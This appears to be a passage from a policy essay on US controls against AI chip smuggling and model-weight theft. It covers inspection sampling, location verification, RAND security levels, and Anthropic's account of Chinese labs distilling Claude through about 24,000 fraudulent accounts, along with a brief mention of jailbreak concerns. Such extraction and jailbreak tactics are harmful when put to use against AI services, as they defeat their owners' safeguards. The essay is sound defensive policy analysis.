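The public allegations alone cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says this is about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025, which implies a legal supply of about 1.2 million. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled units brings China's total AI computing power to about 1.9 million, of which roughly a third would be smuggled. The share would be about a fifth at the low end of Epoch AI's range and more than half at the high end.

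The middle estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the full range is about 1 to 7 per cent. Smuggling could therefore matter a great deal to Chinese developers even though the smuggled chips are a small share of the global total.

Epoch AI compares 660,000 H100-equivalents with the computing power that xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the time. But xAI could plan its purchases around a few large sites, whereas smuggled chips often reach China in orders of a few hundred for many buyers. A third of China's computing power would be less useful for developing a frontier model if it were spread among hundreds of companies than if the same chips were in one cluster. The largest alleged schemes are an exception, because they could supply enough servers for a big data centre.

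Those schemes account for most of the chips in the known cases. Super Micro and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, at 252,000 of 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counted them separately because Megaspeed appeared to be a different company from Company-1 and to have other suppliers. The December indictment now links Megaspeed to people in the Super Micro case. If both entries include some of the same servers, the list's total is too high.

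The concentration might mean that a few big operations carry most of the trade, or only that big operations are easier to notice because they leave behind invoices, warehouses and complaints from auditors. Journalists found many small sellers in China, which suggests that a good deal of the trade would continue even if the big operations closed.

### How far do these networks resemble Khan's?

Profit drives the chip trade at least as clearly as it drove the Khan network. One reseller on Epoch AI's list allegedly handled chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price and $103 million on resale. In the Super Micro case, Jay Clayton, the US Attorney at the time, said the defendants lied "to drive sales and generate revenues". The sums are also much larger, with Company-1's purchases totaling more than ten times the highest estimate of what Libya paid Khan's network. With so much money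 available, arresting a broker may do little unless it deters others.

Both kinds of network also depend on lawful companies. Super Micro's compliance staff allegedly thought they were approving sales to a cloud company, much as Khan's Malaysian workers thought they were supplying the oil industry. But Khan spread his order among many workshops, whereas a chip smuggler must get past a single manufacturer that keeps records of every machine it sells. An insider who can approve the sale is therefore very valuable.

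The evidence that a state directs the chip trade is weaker than the evidence of Pakistan's part in Khan's sales. The closest is the allegation that some of Megaspeed's customers, including a conglomerate that Scribner mentions, had ties to the Chinese military. If true, that would be evidence of who wanted the chips, but not of whether an official ordered anyone to smuggle them.

Some of China's behaviour is weak evidence against a central buying campaign. After Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. But a government could keep out the H20 to help its own chipmakers and still welcome smuggled B200s, which are much more powerful. It could also leave the brokers alone. The threat of exposure moved Pakistan to act against Khan, but it would put much less pressure on China, where nobody has to deny the trade.

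## Which controls on AI chips would work better?

American officials can do very little about a restricted chip once it is in China, so a better control has to stop the sale or quickly show that a chip has gone missing. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) said that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department could reliably tell who held an AI chip after export. Nvidia has since released tracking software, but governments have already tried most of the other available tools on nuclear goods.

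### Licences for five more countries

A licence requirement means an official must approve a sale before it goes ahead, as with nuclear machine tools. Since 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had decided that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. BIS put the rule into force before asking for public comments, so the details may still change. Morrison Foerster gives the deadline for comments as 19 January 2027.

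If the rule had existed in 2024, it might have covered Company-1, the Southeast Asian firm in the Super Micro case. An official could then have asked where the firm would put $2.5 billion worth of servers. Executives who allegedly forged records for Super Micro could have forged them for BIS too. But lying on a licence application is itself an offence, and prosecutors can prove it without tracing any servers to China.

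BIS exempted customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. This lets big American cloud companies keep building data centres in Malaysia and spares BIS from reviewing many applications. But having an American headquarters or parent company is weak evidence that a customer is honest, since several of the people whom prosecutors accuse of diverting chips are US citizens or worked for an American company. A smuggler might also set up an American parent company to qualify, and the difficulty of doing so would depend on what proof BIS requires.

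Much of the burden falls on honest local companies, which have to wait for a licence while their American competitors do not. Their governments have reacted cautiously. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore was reviewing the details with American officials and that Indonesia was asking its data-centre industry about the likely effects. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would look more closely at data centres.

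The rule's main weakness is that it covers only listed countries, so smugglers can move their trade to others. CNAS says someone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. A sudden rise in chip exports to a country that is building few data centres would suggest that smugglers had moved there. BIS could then add that country to the list, but CNAS warns that broad licensing gives foreign firms a reason to design products that don't rely on American suppliers.

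### Making sellers know their customers

A manufacturer can often learn more about a buyer than a licensing officer, because it negotiates the sale and may service the machines afterwards. Germany relied on this knowledge when it tightened its export rules after the Iraq scandal.

A government could go further with chips and let only certified distributors sell them. Distributors would have to record the final customer for every chip, report suspicious orders and open their books to auditors, or lose the certificate. Smugglers would have more trouble buying through an obscure reseller, but honest small buyers would have fewer places to shop, and someone would have to pay for the audits.

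Certification could be combined with a legal duty on chip makers to check their customers. The November rule requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including anyone who indirectly owns or controls them. BIS's January 2026 conditions for chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, put a similar duty on the buyer, who must screen its own users so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

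Nvidia has begun to do some of this without waiting for Congress. It now asks neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, for a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to a report in The Information and notes that Nvidia has not published the requirements. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to become official partners, which is close to a private certification scheme (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Nvidia also announced a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

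The recent cases give little reason to trust vetting alone. Almost any certification scheme would have approved Super Micro, whose co-founder is among the accused. Nvidia vetted Megaspeed and accepted it despite its unclear ownership. A legal duty would probably help most in a case like Megaspeed's, because Nvidia would have had to establish who owned the company before selling to it or risk a fine.

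### What can 300 random checks find?

IAEA inspectors compare a plant operator's records with a random sample of its containers of nuclear material, rather than measuring every container. Chip inspectors could do the same with serial numbers.

Suppose a cloud company says it has 100,000 chips, but 1 per cent of them are missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of being where it should be, so the chance that 300 checks all find the chip in place is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of chips missing but hardly at all on the size of the stock, as long as it is large. If only 0.1 per cent were missing, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

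All of this assumes that an inspector can tell a working chip from a substitute. The table gives the chance that 300 checks expose the diversion when someone has replaced every missing chip with a dummy.

| Share replaced by dummies | Inspector spots every dummy | Inspector spots half | Inspector spots one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
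| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |

The figures in the two right-hand columns are optimistic because they assume that each dummy has an independent chance of being detected. An inspector whose method misses one dummy will probably miss them all.

The alleged use of dummy servers at Company-1 shows why inspectors need to test the chips they sample. If half the servers at a site are missing, five random checks have a 97 per cent chance of landing on at least one missing server. The inspectors there needed to switch on the machines they sampled, rather than sample more of them, and make each chip run a calculation or answer a coded challenge, which a replica could not do. Testing 300 chips this way would take longer than reading their labels and might interrupt paying customers, but it seems manageable even at a large site.

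Inspectors also have to arrive without warning. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Every chip would have passed the test on the day of the visit. Two dishonest companies could also shuttle the same chips between them if inspectors visited them in turn. Nuclear inspectors guard against this by making some visits at short notice and visiting linked sites simultaneously.

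BIS cannot simply copy this. The IAEA inspects under agreements that states have signed, whereas an American official needs permission to enter a data centre in Malaysia, and asking for it may alert the owner. Sellers could partly solve this by making unannounced visits a condition of sale.

### How a delayed signal shows where a chip is

Location verification means checking from a distance that a chip is in or near the place where it is supposed to be. It does the job that seals and cameras do at a nuclear plant between inspections. The method relies on the fact that light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond. A check from Singapore might go like this:

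1. A trusted server at a known address in Singapore sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key, and notes how long the reply took.
4. If it took 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is at most 400 km away.

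A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not reply over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. Slow equipment and indirect cables can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a late reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved. A fast reply is much stronger evidence. (A radio link can carry a signal about half as fast again as ordinary fibre, so a cautious inspector would read 4 milliseconds as 600 km. That still rules out China.)

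Location checks are less useful where countries are close together. A circle of 400 km around Taipei includes part of the Chinese coast, so a check there would need a much quicker reply. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, the method could not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the water in Malaysia.

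A successful check also does not show who is using the chip or for what. A Chinese company could be renting it remotely, which is a separate problem. A chip that stops replying may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a firewall, so a missing reply is mainly a reason to send an inspector.

The method works only if the key stays secret. If engineers can extract it, they can leave a small computer in Singapore to answer the checks while the chip runs in Shenzhen. CNAS says manufacturers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and would need to strengthen those features considerably. A broker with a few hundred chips probably could not extract the key, but a state laboratory might, and it could then sell or give the technique to brokers.

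CNAS also describes two stronger mechanisms. One would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could not link them into a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. The other would make a chip stop or slow down once it had used up its operating licence. Either could make a smuggled chip less useful, which a location check cannot do. Both need much more research, though, and a flaw in either could disable an honest customer's data centre.

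### What has Nvidia deployed?

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), it lets customers monitor how their chips perform in different data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and combines server data with signal delays to judge whether the chips are where they should be.

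On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make neoclouds outside the United States use its free Fleet Intelligence tool to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. One company, Megaspeed, reportedly imported well over 100,000 chips.

Requiring the tool is most useful if Nvidia compares the chips that report in with the chips it has sold. A smuggler has no reason to install tracking software on a server bound for China, so the evidence of smuggling would be sold chips that never report in. Nvidia would then have to act on that evidence, for example by refusing the customer's next order and losing the sale.

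### Where does the Chip Security Act stand?

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a check of this kind for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the commerce secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted a chip.

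That version would not necessarily require signals from the chips, although it is known as a tracking bill. The Commerce Department could instead accept on-site audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists statements from the companies themselves as another option, but Company-1's alleged forgeries suggest that such statements would be worth very little. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text calls the audits "periodic", which does not require them to be random or unannounced.

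The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't confirm this, and Foster said it put nothing in writing. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence. That makes it hard to argue that a basic check is impossible, but it doesn't show that such a check could resist a determined attacker.

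The bill had not become law by early December 2026. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which was his first public support for the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed before adding the three bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chances look good, but the strictness of the checks will depend on the final text.

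### Would tracking make American chips less trustworthy?

Critics often mention the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a back door through which officials could read private data. Any back door built for a government may also let in criminals. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip in August 2025 when it argued against building back doors or remote off switches into its chips.

CNAS replies that a location check does not need a back door. The check reveals only the chip's maximum possible distance from the server, and nothing about the data or model the chip is processing. This argument is convincing for a simple timed signal, but less so for software that also collects performance data, which Nvidia, and perhaps the US government, could use to learn a good deal about what a customer is doing. Every extra program that communicates with an outside server also gives hackers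 another target. Independent experts could examine the code, and a law could limit what the tool collects, but neither would remove the risk entirely.

Foreign customers may still refuse chips that report to an American company. China encouraged this worry in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about back doors in the H20 chip. If buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia turned to Chinese chips as a result, the United States would lose sales and know even less about who was training what.

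But the critics need to compare tracking with broader licensing, the likely alternative. A Malaysian company might prefer a chip that reports its rough location to one it has to wait months to buy. BIS considered a similar exchange in October 2023, when it asked for ideas about exempting chips with built-in technical limits. Offering tracked chips without a licence in the five countries would test whether customers object to tracking as much as the industry says.

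### Investigators, informants and fines

These controls will deter people only if someone investigates the gaps they reveal. Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for 2026 to police all dual-use goods. Company-1's purchases alone were worth more than ten times as much. In 2025 BIS had only about a dozen officers posted abroad to check on buyers, and one covered all of Southeast Asia. That officer could not have carried out 300 proper checks at each large data centre in the region.

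A larger budget for BIS would therefore cost little compared with the value of the trade it is trying to stop, although new investigators take time to train. Investigators also need evidence they can show in court, which was often missing in the Khan cases. An employee who brings documents and is willing to testify can supply it.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would give people who report chip smuggling between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines. Chip smuggling seems well suited to rewards, because a large scheme needs warehouse staff, freight agents and accountants, any of whom might prefer a large legal reward to a small share of the smuggling profits. But rewards can attract false accusations, which take up investigators' time. They also depend on the fines being paid, and many smugglers keep their assets where American courts can't reach them.

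The maximum fines can be large compared with the profits. American law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an illegal export, and a prison sentence of up to 20 years. The reseller on Epoch AI's list who allegedly sold $50 million worth of chips for $103 million would have made a gross profit of $53 million, while a fine of twice the resale value would be $206 million. Leaving prison aside, the smuggler would still come out ahead on average if the chance of having to pay that fine were below about one in four.

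The real chance is probably much lower, since much of the trade goes undetected and few smugglers who are caught pay the maximum fine. Raising the maximum would do little to change this. Catching more people would do more, and so would pursuing companies with something to lose in the United States.

### Ranking the tools by evidence

| Rank | Tool | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it |
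|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspection | Nvidia's count at Megaspeed found about 50,000 fewer chips than the company had reportedly imported | Smugglers have fooled inspectors with real chips and allegedly with dummies |
| 2 | Investigation and informants | Informants helped to expose the Khan network | Few of its members served long sentences, and nobody has tested large rewards on chip smugglers |
| 3 | Licensing | Nuclear licences seem to have deterred buyers of the most specialised goods | Officials approved much of what Iraq wanted, and the five-country rule is too new to judge |
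| 4 | Location verification | The physics is sound, and software that uses it covers over 100,000 chips | No public case shows it exposing a smuggler |
| 5 | Seller vetting | Sellers sometimes notice a suspicious buyer before anyone else does | Megaspeed passed Nvidia's vetting, and the Super Micro case involved insiders |

Inspection ranks first even though it has failed badly, because unannounced visits and a test that only a working chip can pass are known remedies for its failures. Location verification ranks low because it lacks results, but it may be the best tool to add next. It costs little per chip, and BIS's few inspectors could use it to decide which data centres to visit.

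## Can model weights be kept from barred users?

Inspectors can count chips but not the copies of a file, which makes model weights more like the drawings Khan took from the Netherlands than the centrifuges he later sold. A thief can copy the weights perfectly while the owner keeps the original and may not notice the theft. Nobody can recall the copies, because a government that seizes one cannot know how many others exist.

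Unlike the drawings, stolen weights work as soon as somebody loads them onto enough chips. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, then one of the leading models. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Whoever holds the weights can also use the model without the owner's monitoring or restrictions.

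### How long does a terabyte take to leave?

A large weight file takes time to copy, which gives its owner some protection. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is then a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a line carrying one gigabit per second could transfer it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At two bytes per weight, the transfer would take twice as long. An investigation that began the next morning would still be too late, so nearly all the protection has to work before the file leaves.

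One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The table shows how long a terabyte would take to get out under different limits, and how much ordinary text could leave at the same rate, assuming about six bytes per word.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for one terabyte | Text that fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits a second | 2.2 hours | 21 million words a second |
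| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.1 million words a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 210,000 words a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 21,000 words a second |

A strict limit on outgoing data gives guards months to notice a theft, but it also restricts the business. A company with 100 million daily users who each receive 5,000 words sends nearly 6 million words a second on average, which is more than a ten-megabit line can carry. The company could set a separate limit for each group of machines, with a much lower one for storage that serves no customers.

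RAND's interviewees, around 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, disagreed strongly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and harm legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that a limit is easy to justify on a storage vault but much harder to justify on a busy public service.

### RAND's five levels

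RAND sorted defences by the attacker they should usually stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, access controls and logs |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | A limited number of monitored copies, guarded data centres, outside testing |
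| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for some employees |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

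Each extra copy of the weights adds risk, because a thief needs only one. A company can guard its main store well and still lose the model from a forgotten copy on a research machine. Each person with access also adds risk. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers use the weights without being able to copy them would ease this conflict, because a large staff could then keep working with the model.

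Experts agreed less about the highest security levels. A few thought level 3 would be enough against anybody, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A first draft of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

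China, the main target of the chip controls, would be among the attackers at levels 4 and 5. Level 3 might keep a model from a terrorist group, but by RAND's definition it offers no assurance against a major intelligence service.

### What have the laboratories built?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published more than most about how it protects model weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it was using more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Two people had to approve any access, and the company had begun limiting the rate of outgoing data so that a file as large as the weights would take longer to steal. It designed these controls mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

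A year later the industry as a whole seems to have been at about the same point. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, put the leading companies at roughly RAND's level 3. It argued that they should first improve protection for models they use only internally, because some of these have no safeguards and outsiders know little about them. OpenAI accepts in its safety policy that an unreleased model may need extra security if it reaches a critical level of capability, but according to the essay, the details are vague or missing.

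An earlier critique, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and that Anthropic did not seem on track to do so in time. The company's later statements partly support that judgement. In May 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, partly to measure how much work would be lost to the restrictions. The prototype did not include matching physical security. Anthropic now aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, and says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

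That admission is candid, but it comes from the company itself, which removed parts of the public version to avoid helping thieves. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, but no inspector has the job of checking what the company withheld. Governments impose security rules on nuclear and chemical plants, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign that the US government would do the same for AI laboratories.

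Securing a model's weights would not protect the techniques used to build it. RAND notes in a follow-up report that a company can keep weights in one place, while the techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. An engineer who changes jobs takes some of those techniques along. A rival that had them would still need the chips to train its own model, so the weights remain the better thing to guard.

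### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No government or criminal group has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading model that its owner meant to keep secret, but weights have leaked. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked and could not be recovered. Meta was sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers in March 2023 when a copy appeared online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, and its chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks came after the developer had shared the weights with outsiders, which is a reason to keep the number of copies small.

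Other incidents came close enough to be worrying. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The group could apparently use the model, which is serious, but Anthropic could cut off that access, which would have been impossible if the group had taken the weights.

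The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring. A nuclear plant that loses uranium may find a gap in its accounts, but a laboratory whose weights are copied still has the originals. If the laboratory does discover the theft, it may prefer to keep quiet, and a spy agency that stole the weights would also have strong reason not to disclose it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

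### Learning from another model's answers

A barred user can also get some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the laboratories allegedly went through services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of other customers.

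The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which could pass for normal use by a keen customer. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns from a pattern across accounts, in which huge numbers of similar prompts targeted the same few skills, such as coding and the use of software tools. It linked the accounts to the laboratories through network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

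The three cases differ greatly in size. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent of the total. A laboratory might produce that many just by comparing a rival's model with its own. Anthropic would reply that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is more useful for training than for testing.

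None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify much of it. The company also has an interest in the result, since it competes with these laboratories and supports the chip controls. Fortune (2026) reported doubts about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic says the laboratories broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, which would be a breach of contract and very different from smuggling.

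A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained. Anthropic argues that their progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, so chip controls would limit it. The second claim is plausible, because a laboratory still has to train the new model. But if answers from Claude can replace some of the computing a laboratory would otherwise need, it can do more with the same number of smuggled chips, which weakens the controls.

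Limits on outgoing data help little here. If each of the 16 million answers ran to 1,000 words, they would total about 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the model in the earlier example, and the company would have sent them all on purpose. The defences are more like a bank's fraud detection. Anthropic has tightened its checks on the types of account that fraudsters used most, built software to spot coordinated requests and begun sharing technical clues with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a copy.

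These measures had not ended the problem by September. Anthropic again named Moonshot and DeepSeek among laboratories copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Some of those cases may overlap with February's, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one case involved its Fable or Mythos class of model, which it had not yet released in February.

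Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) go further in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that controls on weights are futile because an adversary can extract a model's behaviour and some of its training data through its public service. They would rather keep personal data out of commercial models and keep military systems separate from those models. The February campaigns support their point that a model's behaviour can be extracted through its public service, but also suggest why weights are still worth protecting. MiniMax allegedly needed 13 million exchanges and a training run of its own to imitate some of Claude's skills, whereas someone who stole the weights would have had all of those skills in an afternoon.

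### The control that BIS never enforced

The US government has had trouble deciding what to control. In January 2025 BIS created a classification for model weights, 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and would have required licences for chips almost everywhere. The classification covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, a threshold hardly any model had then reached. It exempted weights that had already been published.

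Companies and allied governments protested, mostly about the chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster describes the next year and a half as a period of confusion about which parts still applied. A rule of 19 November 2026 then formally removed 4E091, so there is no longer a classification written for model weights. Broader rules on military users might still apply to a laboratory that sends its weights abroad, but the company would have to work out for itself whether they do.

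The loss is smaller than it looks. An export classification can stop a laboratory from selling its weights to a barred buyer or storing them in a risky country, but it doesn't prevent theft. The companies with the most valuable weights already have strong commercial reasons to keep them secret.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Between those two decisions about weights, the US government tried to control access to the models themselves. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

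The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials seemed worried that a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, could help users find flaws in software. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and said it revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

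On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew all the controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The Washington Examiner (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*) reported that the company had added more safeguards in the meantime and planned to restore access the next day.

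The legal tool was similar to the catch-all controls on nuclear goods. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction because a foreign military intelligence service might benefit. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found this use of the power new in two ways. BIS had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled item. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the software stayed where it was. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but the withdrawal seems to have left the question open.

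The order kept the model from barred users, but it cut off every customer to reach a few. Anthropic could stop all access within hours because the weights had never left its control, whereas a nuclear supplier could not stop the use of a centrifuge it had already delivered. The order also locked out many of the people who build such models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70 per cent. Some of those people will have become citizens, but any laboratory would still find a ban on foreign nationals hard to cope with.

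### Models that anyone may download

The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a model called GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to the order and say that Z.ai advertised the model's "borderless access". A company cannot train a large model in a day, so the order affected at most the timing and the advertising. Their claim that customers noticed how quickly an American service could disappear is more convincing.

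Models like GLM-5.2 have open weights, meaning that the developer publishes them. Export controls can do little about such models, because Washington has little power over what a Chinese laboratory publishes, and removing a file from a website does not remove the copies people have already made. RAND left published models out of its plans because guarding one copy achieves nothing when anyone may have another. A barred user still needs chips to run the largest models, but Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that smaller ones can run on consumer hardware, where they are very hard to detect.

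How much this undermines weight security depends on how good the open models are. The best open models still trail the best closed ones by some months, though Graylin and Rosenwasser say the leading Chinese models are at or near the frontier. They also report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024, and for about 61 per cent of use among its top models in 2026. The 2026 figure probably overstates their share of the whole market, since many large customers buy directly from American laboratories.

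Keeping weights secret is therefore most valuable while a model can do something dangerous that no open model can. Once an open model catches up, a terrorist group can use that instead of stealing weights. Secrecy delays access, and falling costs tend to shorten the delay. Developers of open models could lengthen it by testing for dangerous abilities before they publish, because nobody can withhold the weights afterwards. Chinese laboratories would need to take part, and American licences cannot compel them to.

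### Did the encryption controls fail for the same reason?

The United States has tried to stop the spread of software before. In the early 1990s it classed as a munition strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. American companies often had to sell foreigners a weaker version. Khlaaf and colleagues note in their history of technology controls that the long debate ended in looser controls.

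PGP, a free encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, shows why export controls on encryption were so hard to sustain. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years deciding whether to charge Zimmermann, then dropped the case in 1996. That same year, a federal judge held that encryption source code was a form of speech. Supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers overseas later scanned printed code back into computers. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption too, and foreign firms were ready to sell it. By early 2000 Washington had dropped most of the restrictions on commercial products.

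Open-weight models are in much the same position as PGP. People can copy them for free, foreign developers supply them, and many honest users want them. A ban on publishing American weights might also be challenged on free-speech grounds, though it is far from clear that a court would treat a trillion unreadable numbers like source code that a programmer can study.

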